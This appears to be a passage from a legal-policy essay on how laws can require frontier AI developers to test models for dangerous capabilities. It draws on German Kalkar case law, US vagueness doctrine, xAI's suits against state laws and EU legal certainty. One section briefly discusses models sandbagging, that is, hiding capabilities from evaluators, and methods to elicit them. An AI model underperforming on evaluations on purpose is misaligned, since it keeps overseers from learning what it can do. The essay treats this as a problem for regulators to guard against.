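Legislatures can also let an agency change the test. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that agencies can generally act faster and know more about technical subjects. A statute, however, has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. The AI Act lets an agency adjust the test for which models it covers. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and allows the Commission to change that number and supplement the benchmarks.

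A mandate can still go out of date if the agency can change only some of its terms. SB 1047 would have let the agency adjust the computing threshold, but a model would also have had to cost more than $100 million to train, and only a new statute could have changed that figure. As computing became cheaper, the bill could have stopped covering some powerful models, whatever the agency did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as change its value. Under Clause A, an agency that could only change numbers might raise the token budget to 50 million, but it couldn't require a version of the model without refusals.

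Broader powers make it easier for an agency to present a political choice as a technical one. When the Commission allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the limit on the road, the cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. The EU's General Court agreed in 2018 that the Commission had no power to loosen a limit the legislature had set. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022, but because the cities weren't entitled to sue. American agencies face a similar risk, since courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If an agency updates a testing rule every year, its opponents can challenge each update.

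#### Secret and rotating tests

Developers find it harder to prepare for questions they haven't seen. The law can reduce this uncertainty by stating the token budget, the number of attempts and the subjects in advance, but developers still can't check the questions for errors. QbitAI reports that Epoch began its audit of FrontierMath after OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while using it. If OpenAI had never seen the problems, the errors might have gone unnoticed for longer. A regulator that keeps its test secret therefore needs independent experts to check it, and developers need a way to appeal against a result.

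FrontierMath also shows that secrecy is hard to arrange. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, had the solutions to 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems. This doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 Epoch had kept back. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was reversed on the easier tiers. Still, a company that helps pay for a compulsory test should not have the answers.

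Rotating tests can be public, because they go out of use before developers have much time to train on them. OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, which uses recent flaws, is an example. Epoch has also published a benchmark of unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. Epoch expects contamination as people publish solutions, but it can filter the problems by the date a model's training data ended. Rotation makes scores harder to compare over time. If models score 60% on this year's questions and 50% on next year's, the models may have become worse or the questions harder.

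#### References to the latest edition

Where the law allows it, a rule can cite "the latest edition" of an outside document. This is the fastest way to update a rule, but it gives the lawmaker the least control. Voters cannot remove the people who write technical protocols for AI testing, and those people will often work for the companies that must follow the protocols.

Developers would also have to watch for changes. Epoch has changed FrontierMath's problems, grading software and token limits at various times. If a law had required "the current version" of Tier 4, the test would have gone from 50 problems to 43 on June 12, 2026, and a developer halfway through its runs would not have known which set counted. It would help if the law delayed each new edition by three months and let the regulator reject it during that time. An official would then be responsible for each change, although a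 busy regulator might let most pass without reading them closely.

### What an old test is still good for

A regulator can still use an out-of-date test to catch gross neglect. A developer that hasn't run last year's test has no good excuse, and the regulator can prove the breach without debating the latest research. OSHA's limit for toluene is useful in the same limited way, since it still prohibits employers from exposing workers to 500 parts per million. A model's success on an old test also remains evidence of danger, because a model that can break into a network with only 10 million tokens won't be less dangerous with a bigger budget.

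Old tests also show how models change over time. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with earlier ones. AISI says that without the limit, success rates would be too high for it to calculate time horizons. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* likewise gives every model the same 68 problems and budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two. If a later model solves 20, the improvement won't be due to easier questions or a larger budget.

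Comparing models at a single fixed budget has a known bias, though, because it can miss what newer models do with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing different generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. A law could require developers to report scores at, for example, 2.5 million, 10 million and 50 million tokens, and let the regulator add a higher budget each year. The lowest budget would keep results comparable with those of older models, and the highest would come closer to what a well-funded attacker could do. The extra runs would use some computing power. The greater risk is that developers and regulators come to treat the old test as sufficient, particularly if courts decide that passing it also protects a developer from liability.

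## Germany's three tiers of technical standards and the Kalkar decision

German safety law seldom prescribes technical details, so it contains fewer tests and limits that can go out of date. A typical statute sets up a licensing or inspection procedure, states a broad goal such as preventing damage from a nuclear plant, and names one of three levels of technique that the operator must reach. Marburger's 1981 lecture *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* describes these levels and the arguments about them. All three are standards in Kaplow's sense, even though the lowest has "rules" in its name, because an authority or court has to work out what the level required in a particular case.

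| Tier | Who settles its content | What shows that a technique belongs to it | How far it lags behind research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*) | Most practitioners in the field | Wide acceptance and a record of success in use | Furthest, because a technique has to spread first |
| State of the art (*Stand der Technik*) | Authorities and courts, with experts' advice | Trials showing that it works in practice, even if few people use it yet | Less, by the time the trials take |
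| State of science and technology (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*) | Authorities and courts, which must also consider scientific research | Tested scientific findings, including those of a minority | Least, by the time it takes to check a finding |

Suppose a factory must limit the dust from its chimney. Under the lowest tier, the owner can install the filter that most similar factories have used for years. Under the middle tier, the owner must install a better filter that has worked in a pilot plant, even if no competitor has bought one. If research then showed that dust too fine for any existing filter damages lungs, the top tier could keep the factory closed until somebody invented a filter that caught it.

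The leading decision on the tiers is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The judges explained that under the lowest tier, authorities and courts only have to find out what most practising engineers think, but the law then lags behind new technology. The middle tier reduces the lag but makes the facts harder to establish, because authorities and courts can no longer rely on general agreement and have to enter the engineers' disputes. Under the top tier, an operator must take the precautions that the latest scientific findings show to be necessary. If those precautions are not yet technically possible, the authority must refuse the licence.

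Marburger argues that an authority applying the latest science must consider an outsider's findings as well as the prevailing view, but only once experiments have tested them. If the top tier included every new theory, as a literal reading would require, it would admit more errors than the two tiers below it and could produce a less safe plant, despite being the strictest legal level.

### The middle tier in environmental and IT law

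The best-known definition of *Stand der Technik* is in Section 3(6) of the Federal Immission Control Act, which deals with pollution and noise from industrial sites. It is the stage of development of advanced processes, equipment or operating methods that makes the practical suitability of a measure, such as one to limit emissions or keep a plant safe, appear assured. An annex lists about a dozen criteria, including comparable methods that have worked in operation, advances in scientific knowledge, and the time needed to introduce a better technique. Authorities must also weigh costs against benefits, but they do so for the type of plant, so a company can't escape the duty by arguing that it is short of money.

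IT security law now uses the same tier, the *Stand der Technik*. The BSI Act, which the German parliament rewrote in 2025 to carry out the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, requires companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage the risks to their computer systems, and their measures are supposed to meet that standard. When parliament introduced such a duty for critical infrastructure in 2015, the government's explanatory notes adapted the Immission Control Act's definition of the term, replacing emissions with threats to the availability, integrity and confidentiality of computer systems. Industry associations can propose technical standards for their sector, and the Federal Office for Information Security decides whether these are suitable. IT security law is probably the closest German precedent for AI testing, because attackers' methods change quickly and companies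 make the first assessment of their own security.

### The farmer and the fast breeder

On December 18, 1972, the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. It was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce plutonium as further fuel while it runs. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have the permit revoked, but a local administrative court rejected his claim.

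The Atomic Energy Act let authorities license a plant if the operator had taken the precautions necessary under the state of science and technology. The appeal court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament itself should have set more concrete criteria for fast breeders, because of what producing and recycling plutonium could mean for public safety and citizens' rights. The court could not strike down a federal statute itself, so it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

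On August 8, 1978, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. The builders finished the reactor in the 1980s, but it never went into operation.

### How the Court answered the vagueness objection

Part of the objection was that parliament had left a fundamental decision to officials. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that parliament must make such decisions itself where they affect basic rights, but held that it had done so. The Act permitted nuclear power, including fast breeders, and set the main conditions for a licence. Parliament did not yet have to decide whether breeders made sense on an industrial scale, because Kalkar was only a prototype. But if unforeseen developments called the original decision into question, the Constitution could oblige parliament to reconsider it.

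The other part was that "necessary precaution" under the state of science and technology was too imprecise. The Court replied that the precision the Constitution requires depends on the subject and on how strongly the law affects people. Technical safety is difficult because knowledge keeps changing. When parliament uses an open term, the authorities and, if somebody sues, the courts must decide what it requires and keep that interpretation current. They thereby make up for what the judges called the legislature's "regulatory deficit".

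The judges thought that rigid rules, if anyone could write them at all, would hold back both technical development and the protection of basic rights, and would be a "regression at the expense of safety". Under an open term, the requirements become stricter as knowledge grows. The Court therefore held that people must tolerate some legal uncertainty, at least where parliament would otherwise have to pass impractical rules or none.

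The Court applied the same reasoning to residual risk, the chance of harm that remains after every required precaution. Authorities may license a plant even if nobody can exclude future damage with absolute certainty. But the probability of damage must be as low as possible, and the worse the possible harm, the lower it must be. As Marburger reports, damage has to appear "practically excluded" under the state of science and technology. The Court did not require more because human knowledge is always approximate and any new experience may correct it.

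Marburger defends the decision but doubts that costs can be as irrelevant as the judges' wording suggests. Engineers can improve almost any safety system if money doesn't matter, so a duty limited only by human knowledge would have no practical end. He agrees that cost is no excuse where there is clear danger. In the grey area below that, he would let the operator stop adding precautions once the probability of harm is sufficiently small and the expense of doing more would be out of proportion to the gain.

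Much of *Kalkar* supports an open-ended duty to test AI models, but that support is limited. The Federal Constitutional Court said parliament may choose either open or precise terms. Its point about impractical rules also has little force where a workable rule is easy to write, as with a duty to keep every test transcript. The court also compared open terms with *rigid* rules, but an agency can revise a testing protocol every year. Marburger, however, thought binding government regulations would also be too inflexible. OSHA's slow rulemaking supports him, though other agencies may be faster.

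### Years of lawsuits

The ruling settled whether the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional, but the Act's open terms remained hard to apply. Nolte (1984), in *Rechtliche Anforderungen an die technische Sicherheit von Kernanlagen*, reports that nine of the ten nuclear plants under construction in Germany in 1979 were facing a court challenge, and that the tenth soon faced one too.

Nolte attributes the legal uncertainty only partly to the abstract wording. The law had come into force only in 1960, so courts had not yet given its terms a settled meaning, whereas they had done so over many decades for the open terms of police law. Science and technology also kept changing. An authority's finding about what they require holds only for the time it is made, so the next authority has to ask again. Precedent therefore does less to settle the meaning of such a term than of one whose subject stays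 the same.

The number of lawsuits is an imperfect measure of how unclear the law was, because nuclear power was one of the most bitter political disputes of the period and the courts let a wide range of people sue. In one case Nolte cites, they reportedly accepted a plaintiff who lived 375 kilometres from the plant. Opponents would probably have challenged precise rules too, though with fewer arguments about whether a particular design complied.

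Marburger gives the example of an engineer checking whether a concrete ceiling will hold. The engineer needs to know the thickness, the concrete mix and the arrangement of the steel, and gains little from being told that the ceiling must follow the recognised rules. Technical standards supplied such figures in most fields, but in nuclear law they were still largely missing in 1981. Marburger blamed this gap for slow licensing and for judges' long digressions into physics.

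### Wyhl and the limits of judicial review

In 1985 Germany's highest administrative court limited judges' role in scientific disputes when it ruled on the first partial licence for a nuclear plant at Wyhl, in the south-west of the country. *Biblis Klagebegruendung* (Rülle-Hengesbach, 2008), a brief for people who wanted a different plant closed, quotes a later court's summary of the ruling. According to that summary, the law gives the executive the task of evaluating scientific disputes and estimating the resulting risk, and judges may not substitute their own evaluation.

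Judges still check whether the authority had enough data and took account of the state of science and technology at the time of its decision. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2008), Germany's highest administrative court, endorsed this test in a case about a store for spent nuclear fuel at Brunsbüttel. A man living about six kilometres away had challenged the licence. The licensing authority had used reports from two technical inspection bodies, an environmental institute and federal geologists. The lower court had found no fault with the ordinary safety assessment, and the Bundesverwaltungsgericht saw no reason to reopen it.

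The neighbour nevertheless won on another point. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht rejected the lower court's view that he could not demand protection against terrorist attacks on the store, such as a deliberate plane crash, and sent the case back. In 2013 the lower court annulled the licence because of gaps in how the authority had investigated and assessed such attacks. According to Rülle-Hengesbach, a court had similarly reviewed the authority's assessment of earthquake risk at the Mülheim-Kärlich plant and annulled the first partial licence in 1995.

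Rülle-Hengesbach uses Mülheim-Kärlich to argue that courts can examine risk assessments thoroughly. But the 1998 decision that made this annulment final also confirmed that courts should defer to the authority's assessment of risk. The two positions are consistent if courts strictly check what an authority investigated but give it leeway in how it weighed the disputed evidence.

The same distinction would help in the Heron case. The 30 refusals that the developer never investigated are a gap in the data. Whether it should have allowed 50 million tokens per attempt is closer to a scientific dispute, at least if experts disagreed at the time about how much more the model could achieve. A regulator could be strict about the refusals and more cautious about the token limit.

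The German test also applies as of a fixed date, which limits hindsight bias. A scaffold invented after Heron's release could not count against its developer. The test leaves open whether a developer must retest a model that stays on sale for years when better elicitation methods appear, and an AI law would have to settle this. A similar question arose in the Biblis dispute. An official had noted in 2005 that the reactor "of course" did not meet the current state of science and technology. The plaintiffs argued that an operating plant must keep up with that state at all times, but the authority refused to withdraw the licence.

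### One elicitation technique for each tier

Giving a model tools such as a command line in hacking tests probably belongs to the generally recognised rules. All three developers that had disclosed their methods in the Future of Life Institute's comparison provided such tools, and a hacking test without them measures very little. The other five developers had disclosed nothing, so the evidence of general recognition is weaker than it would be for a building material.

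A budget of 50 million tokens, with software that summarises the model's earlier work, is a good candidate for the German *Stand der Technik*. McFadyen and colleagues' hacking results support this choice. A developer could not defend a much smaller budget just by showing that its competitors used one. It could argue that the larger budget costs too much for the safety it adds, because the Immission Control Act's annex makes proportionality part of the legal test. For example, the extra runs would add little safety for a model that helps users write poems.

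The top tier might require training a model on a correct demonstration of a dangerous task, in case the model is hiding what it can do. This method worked for Taylor and colleagues, but only on models deliberately trained to sandbag. On Marburger's reading, an authority would have to take their experiment seriously but could not treat every theory about deceptive models as established.

A top-tier duty would have its most drastic effect if researchers established that advanced models conceal dangerous abilities but no test could reliably reveal them. Under the middle tier, the developer could release the model after applying the best workable method, but under the top tier, as the Court explained it in *Kalkar*, the lack of a reliable test would be a reason to refuse permission.

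### Which tier "beyond best practice" resembles

The lowest German tier is a poor match for the Code of Practice, because a level "beyond best practice" is by definition more than most laboratories do.

There is a good case for matching the Code's "state of the art" to the middle tier, *Stand der Technik*. The phrase is the usual English translation of the German term, though that is weak evidence of what the Code's drafters meant. A better reason is that both standards require more than common practice but not the impossible. The Future Society's reading also fits, since its conditions of expert validation and feasibility are close to the German requirement that a measure's practical suitability appear assured.

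However, the Code's wording sounds more like the top tier. Marburger, quoting another lawyer, places that tier's duty at "the front of scientific progress", which is almost the same as the Code's "forefront of relevant research". The Code also directs developers to allow for under-elicitation in their safety margins, so a developer whose methods are too weak to settle a question can't ignore the doubt. The same idea is behind refusing a licence when the necessary precaution doesn't exist.

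A company that hasn't signed the Code might also cite the phrase "standardised protocols" in Article 55 to argue for the lowest tier, under which following a generally accepted protocol would be enough. But Article 55 requires the protocol to reflect the state of the art as well.

The middle tier is probably the best match for the Code's elicitation duties, because testers can already use the techniques the Code names. The choice of tier would matter for a method that one laboratory published last month and nobody has reproduced. Under the top tier, an authority might already have to consider it, while under the middle tier a developer could reasonably wait for evidence that it works on other models. German law is only an analogy here, because the EU's courts give EU terms their own meaning.

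### Licensed reactors and self-assessed models

A German nuclear operator had to convince an authority that its precautions were sufficient before the plant could run. If the authority had doubts, the plant stayed closed and the operator bore the cost of the delay. Under the AI Act, a developer decides for itself what the state of the art requires and releases the model, and the Commission has to prove a breach afterwards. The same wording is therefore less strict in practice under the AI Act, because a regulator's doubts do not prevent release.

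In *Kalkar*, the Court assumed that public bodies would work out what the law's open terms require. Under self-assessment, much of that work falls first to the company that the law is supposed to control. The Court trusted the executive to adjust safety measures to new knowledge partly because the executive is better equipped to do so than parliament. Developers may be better equipped still, since they know their models best, but they also profit from an early release.

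For the same reason, the deference in *Wyhl* should not extend to developers. German judges leave scientific disputes to an authority that has a public duty to investigate them without bias. Rülle-Hengesbach's brief argues that even this can fail. It alleges that the Hessian authority adopted the view of its technical inspectors without making its own assessment, although those inspectors had been involved with the plant from the start. This is one side's account of a lawsuit, but the worry is stronger when a developer's own staff do the testing. The AI Office would deserve more deference if it had run or closely checked the tests itself. Even then, the EU's Court of Justice can change a fine as well as cancel it, so it has more power to substitute its own judgment than German courts do over a nuclear licence.

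Self-assessment also produces fewer rulings. The Kalkar farmer sued over a permit, which led to the decision that explained the tiers. People who live near a hospital that Heron could help someone attack have no permit to challenge, so they depend on the Commission to bring a case.

The tiers can still be useful where no licence is required. Germany's equipment safety law long required manufacturers to follow the generally recognised rules without obtaining a licence for each product. Its IT security law applies the middle tier to companies that assess their own systems, and makes operators of critical facilities submit evidence at regular intervals. The lowest tier suits self-assessment best, because an outsider can check common practice fairly easily. The middle tier can work if the company has to show its evidence to a competent authority. The top tier's central requirement is that a product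 must wait until the necessary precaution exists. Somebody outside the company needs the power to refuse permission, because otherwise the developer has to enforce that requirement against itself.

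## Vagueness and legal certainty objections to open-ended testing duties

A developer that assesses its own testing has to decide what "state of the art" requires before any regulator or court has ruled on it, and it could face a large fine if it guesses wrong. The legal objection to such a duty concerns both fairness and power.

One objection to open-ended testing duties is that governments should punish people only for breaking duties they could have understood beforehand. On this view, it is unfair to fine a developer for guessing wrong, because no developer can know what a court will later call state-of-the-art elicitation. Another objection is that vague duties give regulators too much power. If a law doesn't define adequate testing, officials must decide for themselves what counts, and they could set a harsher standard for a company they dislike.

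Lack of notice and unequal treatment are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the other. A regulator could give every developer full notice by telling it the required token budget before testing began, but still require 5 million tokens from one developer and 50 million from its rival. If the regulator instead secretly held every developer to 50 million, it would treat them equally but give them no notice.

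### Bridge builders' wages and a truck in a tunnel

The US Constitution forbids governments from taking anyone's liberty or property without "due process of law". The Supreme Court reads this phrase to mean that a law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it requires, or if it gives officials no real guidance on when to enforce it.

In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required the state's contractors to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality". A contractor who paid less could go to prison. The Court found the law uncertain because wages varied with the kind of work, so there was no single current rate, and because nobody could say where the locality ended.

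*Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) reached the opposite result. A federal regulation required drivers carrying explosives or inflammable liquids to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable, and, where feasible, by prearrangement of routes". A Boyce truck was carrying carbon bisulphide, a highly inflammable liquid, through the Holland Tunnel into New York when the cargo exploded and injured about 60 people. The company argued that the regulation was too vague to support a criminal charge. The Court let the prosecution go ahead by six votes to three.

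"So far as practicable" is hardly more exact than "current rate of wages", so the wording alone doesn't explain the different results. The Court relied heavily on the fact that only a *knowing* violation was a crime. Prosecutors had to prove that a safer practicable route existed, and that Boyce knew this or wilfully neglected to find out. Oklahoma's law contained no such requirement. The trucking industry had also helped draft the federal regulation, which made it harder for a trucking company to claim not to understand it.

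The cases also differ in whether the company could find out the relevant facts. Boyce could compare routes on a map before the truck left. The bridge builder needed to know what other employers paid across an undefined area, and even a complete survey would have produced a range of figures.

On the refusals, Heron's developer was in the same position as Boyce. It could see in its own logs that the model had refused 30 tasks, and it could have tested a version without refusals and compared the results. The token budget is more like the wages in *Connally*. If "state of the art" depends on how many tokens rival laboratories allow per attempt, and they don't publish this, even a careful developer can't find out what the standard requires.

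The three dissenters in *Boyce* thought the regulation should have been more precise. Justice Jackson argued that when a legislature lets an agency define crimes, courts should expect considerable precision from the agency, because it has the time and expertise to work out the details. This argument also applies to a testing regulator, but only where the regulator can write a more exact rule that won't soon be out of date.

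### Why companies get less protection

In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The shop said it couldn't tell which of its pipes were covered. The Supreme Court upheld the law and explained why some laws can be vaguer than others.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation because it usually covers a narrower subject, and because businesses plan ahead and can be expected to read the law first. A business may also be able to ask officials what a provision means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws with civil penalties, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. Requiring knowledge or intent makes a vague law easier to defend, since it is hard to claim surprise at being punished for something one knew to be wrong. But courts are much stricter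 if a vague law might discourage people from using a constitutional right such as free speech.

A civil testing duty for large AI companies would benefit from most of this leniency, because these companies employ lawyers and can ask the regulator for clarification. The argument that civil penalties are milder is weaker here, since a company would find a fine of several hundred million euros much worse than the small criminal fines that many individuals face. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Gorsuch similarly questioned whether civil laws should get a weaker vagueness test when their penalties can exceed those of many criminal laws.

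One American case concerns computer security, which is closer to model testing than wages or pipes are. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, sued under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices. Wyndham replied that nobody had told it which security measures the statute required.

A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015. It held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice that its conduct *could* fall within the statute, which weighs harm to consumers against costs and benefits, but not to a list of required measures in advance. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had left out firewalls at critical points and failed to encrypt some customer data. The court thought that after the second break-in, at the latest, the company should have seen that a court might find its security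 inadequate. It also mentioned a 2007 FTC guidebook on data security.

Wyndham's alleged failures were basic, so the case is good authority for punishing a developer that ignores 30 refusals, but weaker authority for punishing one that misses a technique a few researchers had used once.

### When officials have too much choice

*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) shows why officials' discretion needs to be treated separately from notice. A California law required people who loitered or wandered the streets to give police "credible and reliable" identification when asked. Police had stopped Edward Lawson about 15 times in two years. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it let each officer decide what counted as credible. The Court said that minimal guidelines on enforcement were more important than notice.

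A regulator enforcing an open-ended testing duty has far fewer potential targets than a police officer, but its choices may be harder to check. If it brings one case every three years, a developer can't show that the regulator treated similar companies differently, because there will be hardly any similar cases. An elected attorney general might also prefer to pursue a company that voters already dislike. Clause B would give a court little basis for checking that choice, because no developer will have used every testing technique and an official can nearly always name one that is missing.

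Enforcement can also be unfair when a regulator changes its policy and applies the new one to past conduct. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, tightened its policy on brief swearing and nudity in 2004 and then applied it to programmes that had already aired. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set those decisions aside for lack of fair notice. A testing regulator that published guidance accepting 10 million tokens would have trouble fining a developer who relied on it, even if 50 million had since become normal, but it could require 50 million for later tests.

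### Judging an imagined case

A critic of testing duties might well cite *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the most important recent decision on vagueness, because it concerned a law about risk. A federal statute imposed at least 15 years in prison on people convicted of illegally possessing a gun if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Its definition of a violent felony included any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

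Courts had interpreted this to mean that a judge should imagine the *ordinary* case of the earlier crime and estimate how risky it was, ignoring what the defendant had actually done. The Supreme Court asked how anyone could know what an ordinary case of, say, attempted burglary looks like, since the burglar might run away when a homeowner appeared or might fight. The statute also didn't specify how much risk was enough. After trying four times since 2007 to give the clause a workable meaning, the Court declared it void.

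Most testing duties do not have this problem. A regulator applying Clause B would examine a real model and the tests its developer ran. In *Johnson* the Court said it did not doubt that laws may apply a term such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and many criminal laws do.

The Code's misuse floor is closer to *Johnson*, because someone has to imagine who might misuse the model and estimate how much they could achieve with it. But the developer writes that scenario itself, so it at least knows which attackers it has in mind. A regulator could also check the estimate by experiment, for example by hiring five competent programmers, giving them Heron for a month and seeing what they achieve. The judges in *Johnson* could not have found out by experiment what an ordinary burglar does.

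A drafter could still recreate the problem by accident. A duty to test "as thoroughly as a typical malicious user would" requires a court to imagine an ordinary attacker and judge the developer by that attacker's supposed effort. Defining the attacker, as the Code's provisions on model theft do, would avoid this.

### xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

In *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI, which develops the Grok models, has challenged California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used in development, covering 12 topics such as the datasets' sources and whether they contain personal information. A vagueness argument against an open-ended testing duty would be very similar to the one xAI makes against this disclosure duty.

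On January 16, 2026, xAI (2026) moved for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement of the statute while the case continues. It pointed out that the statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", and said it could not know whether a summary had to be 100 words or 100 pages long. The 12 topics are only a minimum, so a company might cover all of them and still fall short. The statute also refers to "training" in some places and "development" in others, and "development" could cover far more data.

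Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4. According to excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he accepted that "high-level summary" might be unclear on its own but thought the list that follows it was precise. xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint and had not claimed that the term was ambiguous by industry standards. He also reasoned that if a statute with no list of factors can be clear enough, one with an incomplete list probably can be too.

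He left other questions open, including the difference between "training" and "development", because they depended on the legislature's intent and on how the industry uses the terms. xAI had also asked whether the law covers systems a company licenses from others, but the judge wouldn't consider this because xAI had not claimed to have any. The decision is provisional, since the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on vagueness, and he said later evidence might change the outcome.

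The ruling should encourage regulators who add examples to an open-ended duty. But the judge did not say how long a summary has to be, and that part of xAI's complaint most resembles the question of how much testing is enough.

Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted general summaries of their training data by January 2026, when California's attorney general had issued no guidance. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts those summaries, xAI's claim that the law would expose its trade secrets becomes much weaker. Acceptance would also answer part of xAI's vagueness claim, because xAI could write something similar.

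California declined to promise not to act against xAI, which had already posted a limited summary. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge treated that refusal as a credible threat of enforcement, which allowed xAI to sue before it had been penalised.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Judges there heard the case on November 18, 2026, and appeared sceptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them did press California on where its power to demand information ends. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the court had published no decision by November 28. The law remains in force, and the lower court has paused its own proceedings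 until the appeal is over.

The appeal may be decided mainly on free speech grounds, because xAI also argues that California is forcing it to speak. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes the vagueness claim as less threatening to other AI transparency laws than the speech claim. This seems right, since a ruling that "high-level summary" is vague would concern one phrase in one statute. A duty to test models also mostly regulates conduct rather than speech, so a court would have less reason to apply the stricter test for laws that restrict speech to it than to a duty to publish the results.

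### xAI's suit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The Act required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring or lending, with civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) lists four constitutional claims. One was that the Act did not define key terms, including "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination", and left the state's attorney general to do so later.

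The claim about undefined terms is weaker than it sounds, because the Act does define "algorithmic discrimination." xAI also argued that this definition violated equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity. A definition can still be unclear as well as unfair.

No judge has ruled on these objections. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) reports that the federal Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side, and that a magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27. But xAI and Colorado had agreed to that order, so it is not a finding that the Act was vague. On May 14 Colorado replaced the Act with a narrower law that mostly requires companies to tell people when AI affects an important decision about them.

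The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that it has no duty of reasonable care, so no court will ever review the part of the old Act that most resembled an open-ended testing duty. The lawsuit is still pending. Colorado adopted final regulations in November 2026, and xAI then had 28 days to ask for an injunction. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI may not seek one. If it does, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules.

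Neither xAI suit concerns a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities, and no reported case appears to challenge such a duty as too vague. xAI brought a further suit in July 2026 against Minnesota's ban on software that creates fake nude images, but AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech claims. Vagueness challenges to testing duties may be absent partly because American states have so far avoided specifying how much testing is required. A developer under California's SB 53 mainly has to follow a framework it wrote itself, and it would have trouble persuading a judge that this framework was too vague to follow.

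### Legal certainty in Europe

Legal certainty, a general principle of EU law, similarly requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their rights and duties. The Court of Justice applies it more strictly when a rule can cost people money. For criminal offences, Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also require the law to define the offence and its penalty beforehand.

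It isn't certain that a fine under the AI Act would count as criminal for this purpose. But EU courts have applied the same principle to competition fines, which can reach 10% of a company's turnover. In *Evonik Degussa* (2008), the Court of Justice rejected a claim that the European Commission had too much freedom in setting these fines. It thought a careful company could foresee roughly how large a fine might be, with a lawyer's help if necessary. AI developers would probably get a similar answer if they complained that a maximum of 3% leaves the size of a fine too uncertain.

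The leading case on an open-ended duty of care is *Intertanko* (C-308/06, 2008). An EU directive required member states to punish pollution from ships if it was caused intentionally, recklessly or through "serious negligence". Shipping organisations, including the tanker owners' association Intertanko, argued that the last phrase was too imprecise because the directive didn't define it.

The Court of Justice upheld the directive. It said an offence is clear enough if people can tell what will make them liable from the text and, if necessary, from the courts' interpretation of it. National legal systems had long used the concept of serious negligence, which the Court described as a patent breach of a duty of care that the person could and should have complied with, given their knowledge, abilities and situation. National laws implementing the directive would also add detail.

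*Intertanko* supports open-ended testing duties only in part. The AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, and negligence is at least as familiar to lawyers as serious negligence. But ordinary negligence is easier to prove, so a developer might be fined for a mistake that was far from obvious. The AI Act is also an EU regulation, so it applies directly, without national laws to fill in the detail.

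The second part of the European answer is *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a decision of the European Court of Human Rights. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold products such as vitamin C, and a French court fined him for selling medicines without being a pharmacist. He argued that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. The European Court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that most categories have grey areas, and said this was no breach if the law was clear in the large majority of cases.

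The judges also expected more of Cantoni because he ran a business. Professionals are used to proceeding with caution. A law may be foreseeable even if they need legal advice to understand it. A lawyer could have told Cantoni that he ran a real risk of prosecution, because France's highest court had consistently applied the definition to products like his.

An AI developer can afford legal advice, but its lawyer has less published material to work from. No court has interpreted Article 55, and most of what the AI Office accepts from developers is private. *Cantoni* relies on professionals being able to find out what the law requires, so it is a weaker argument for punishing them when the answer exists only in a regulator's files or a competitor's laboratory.

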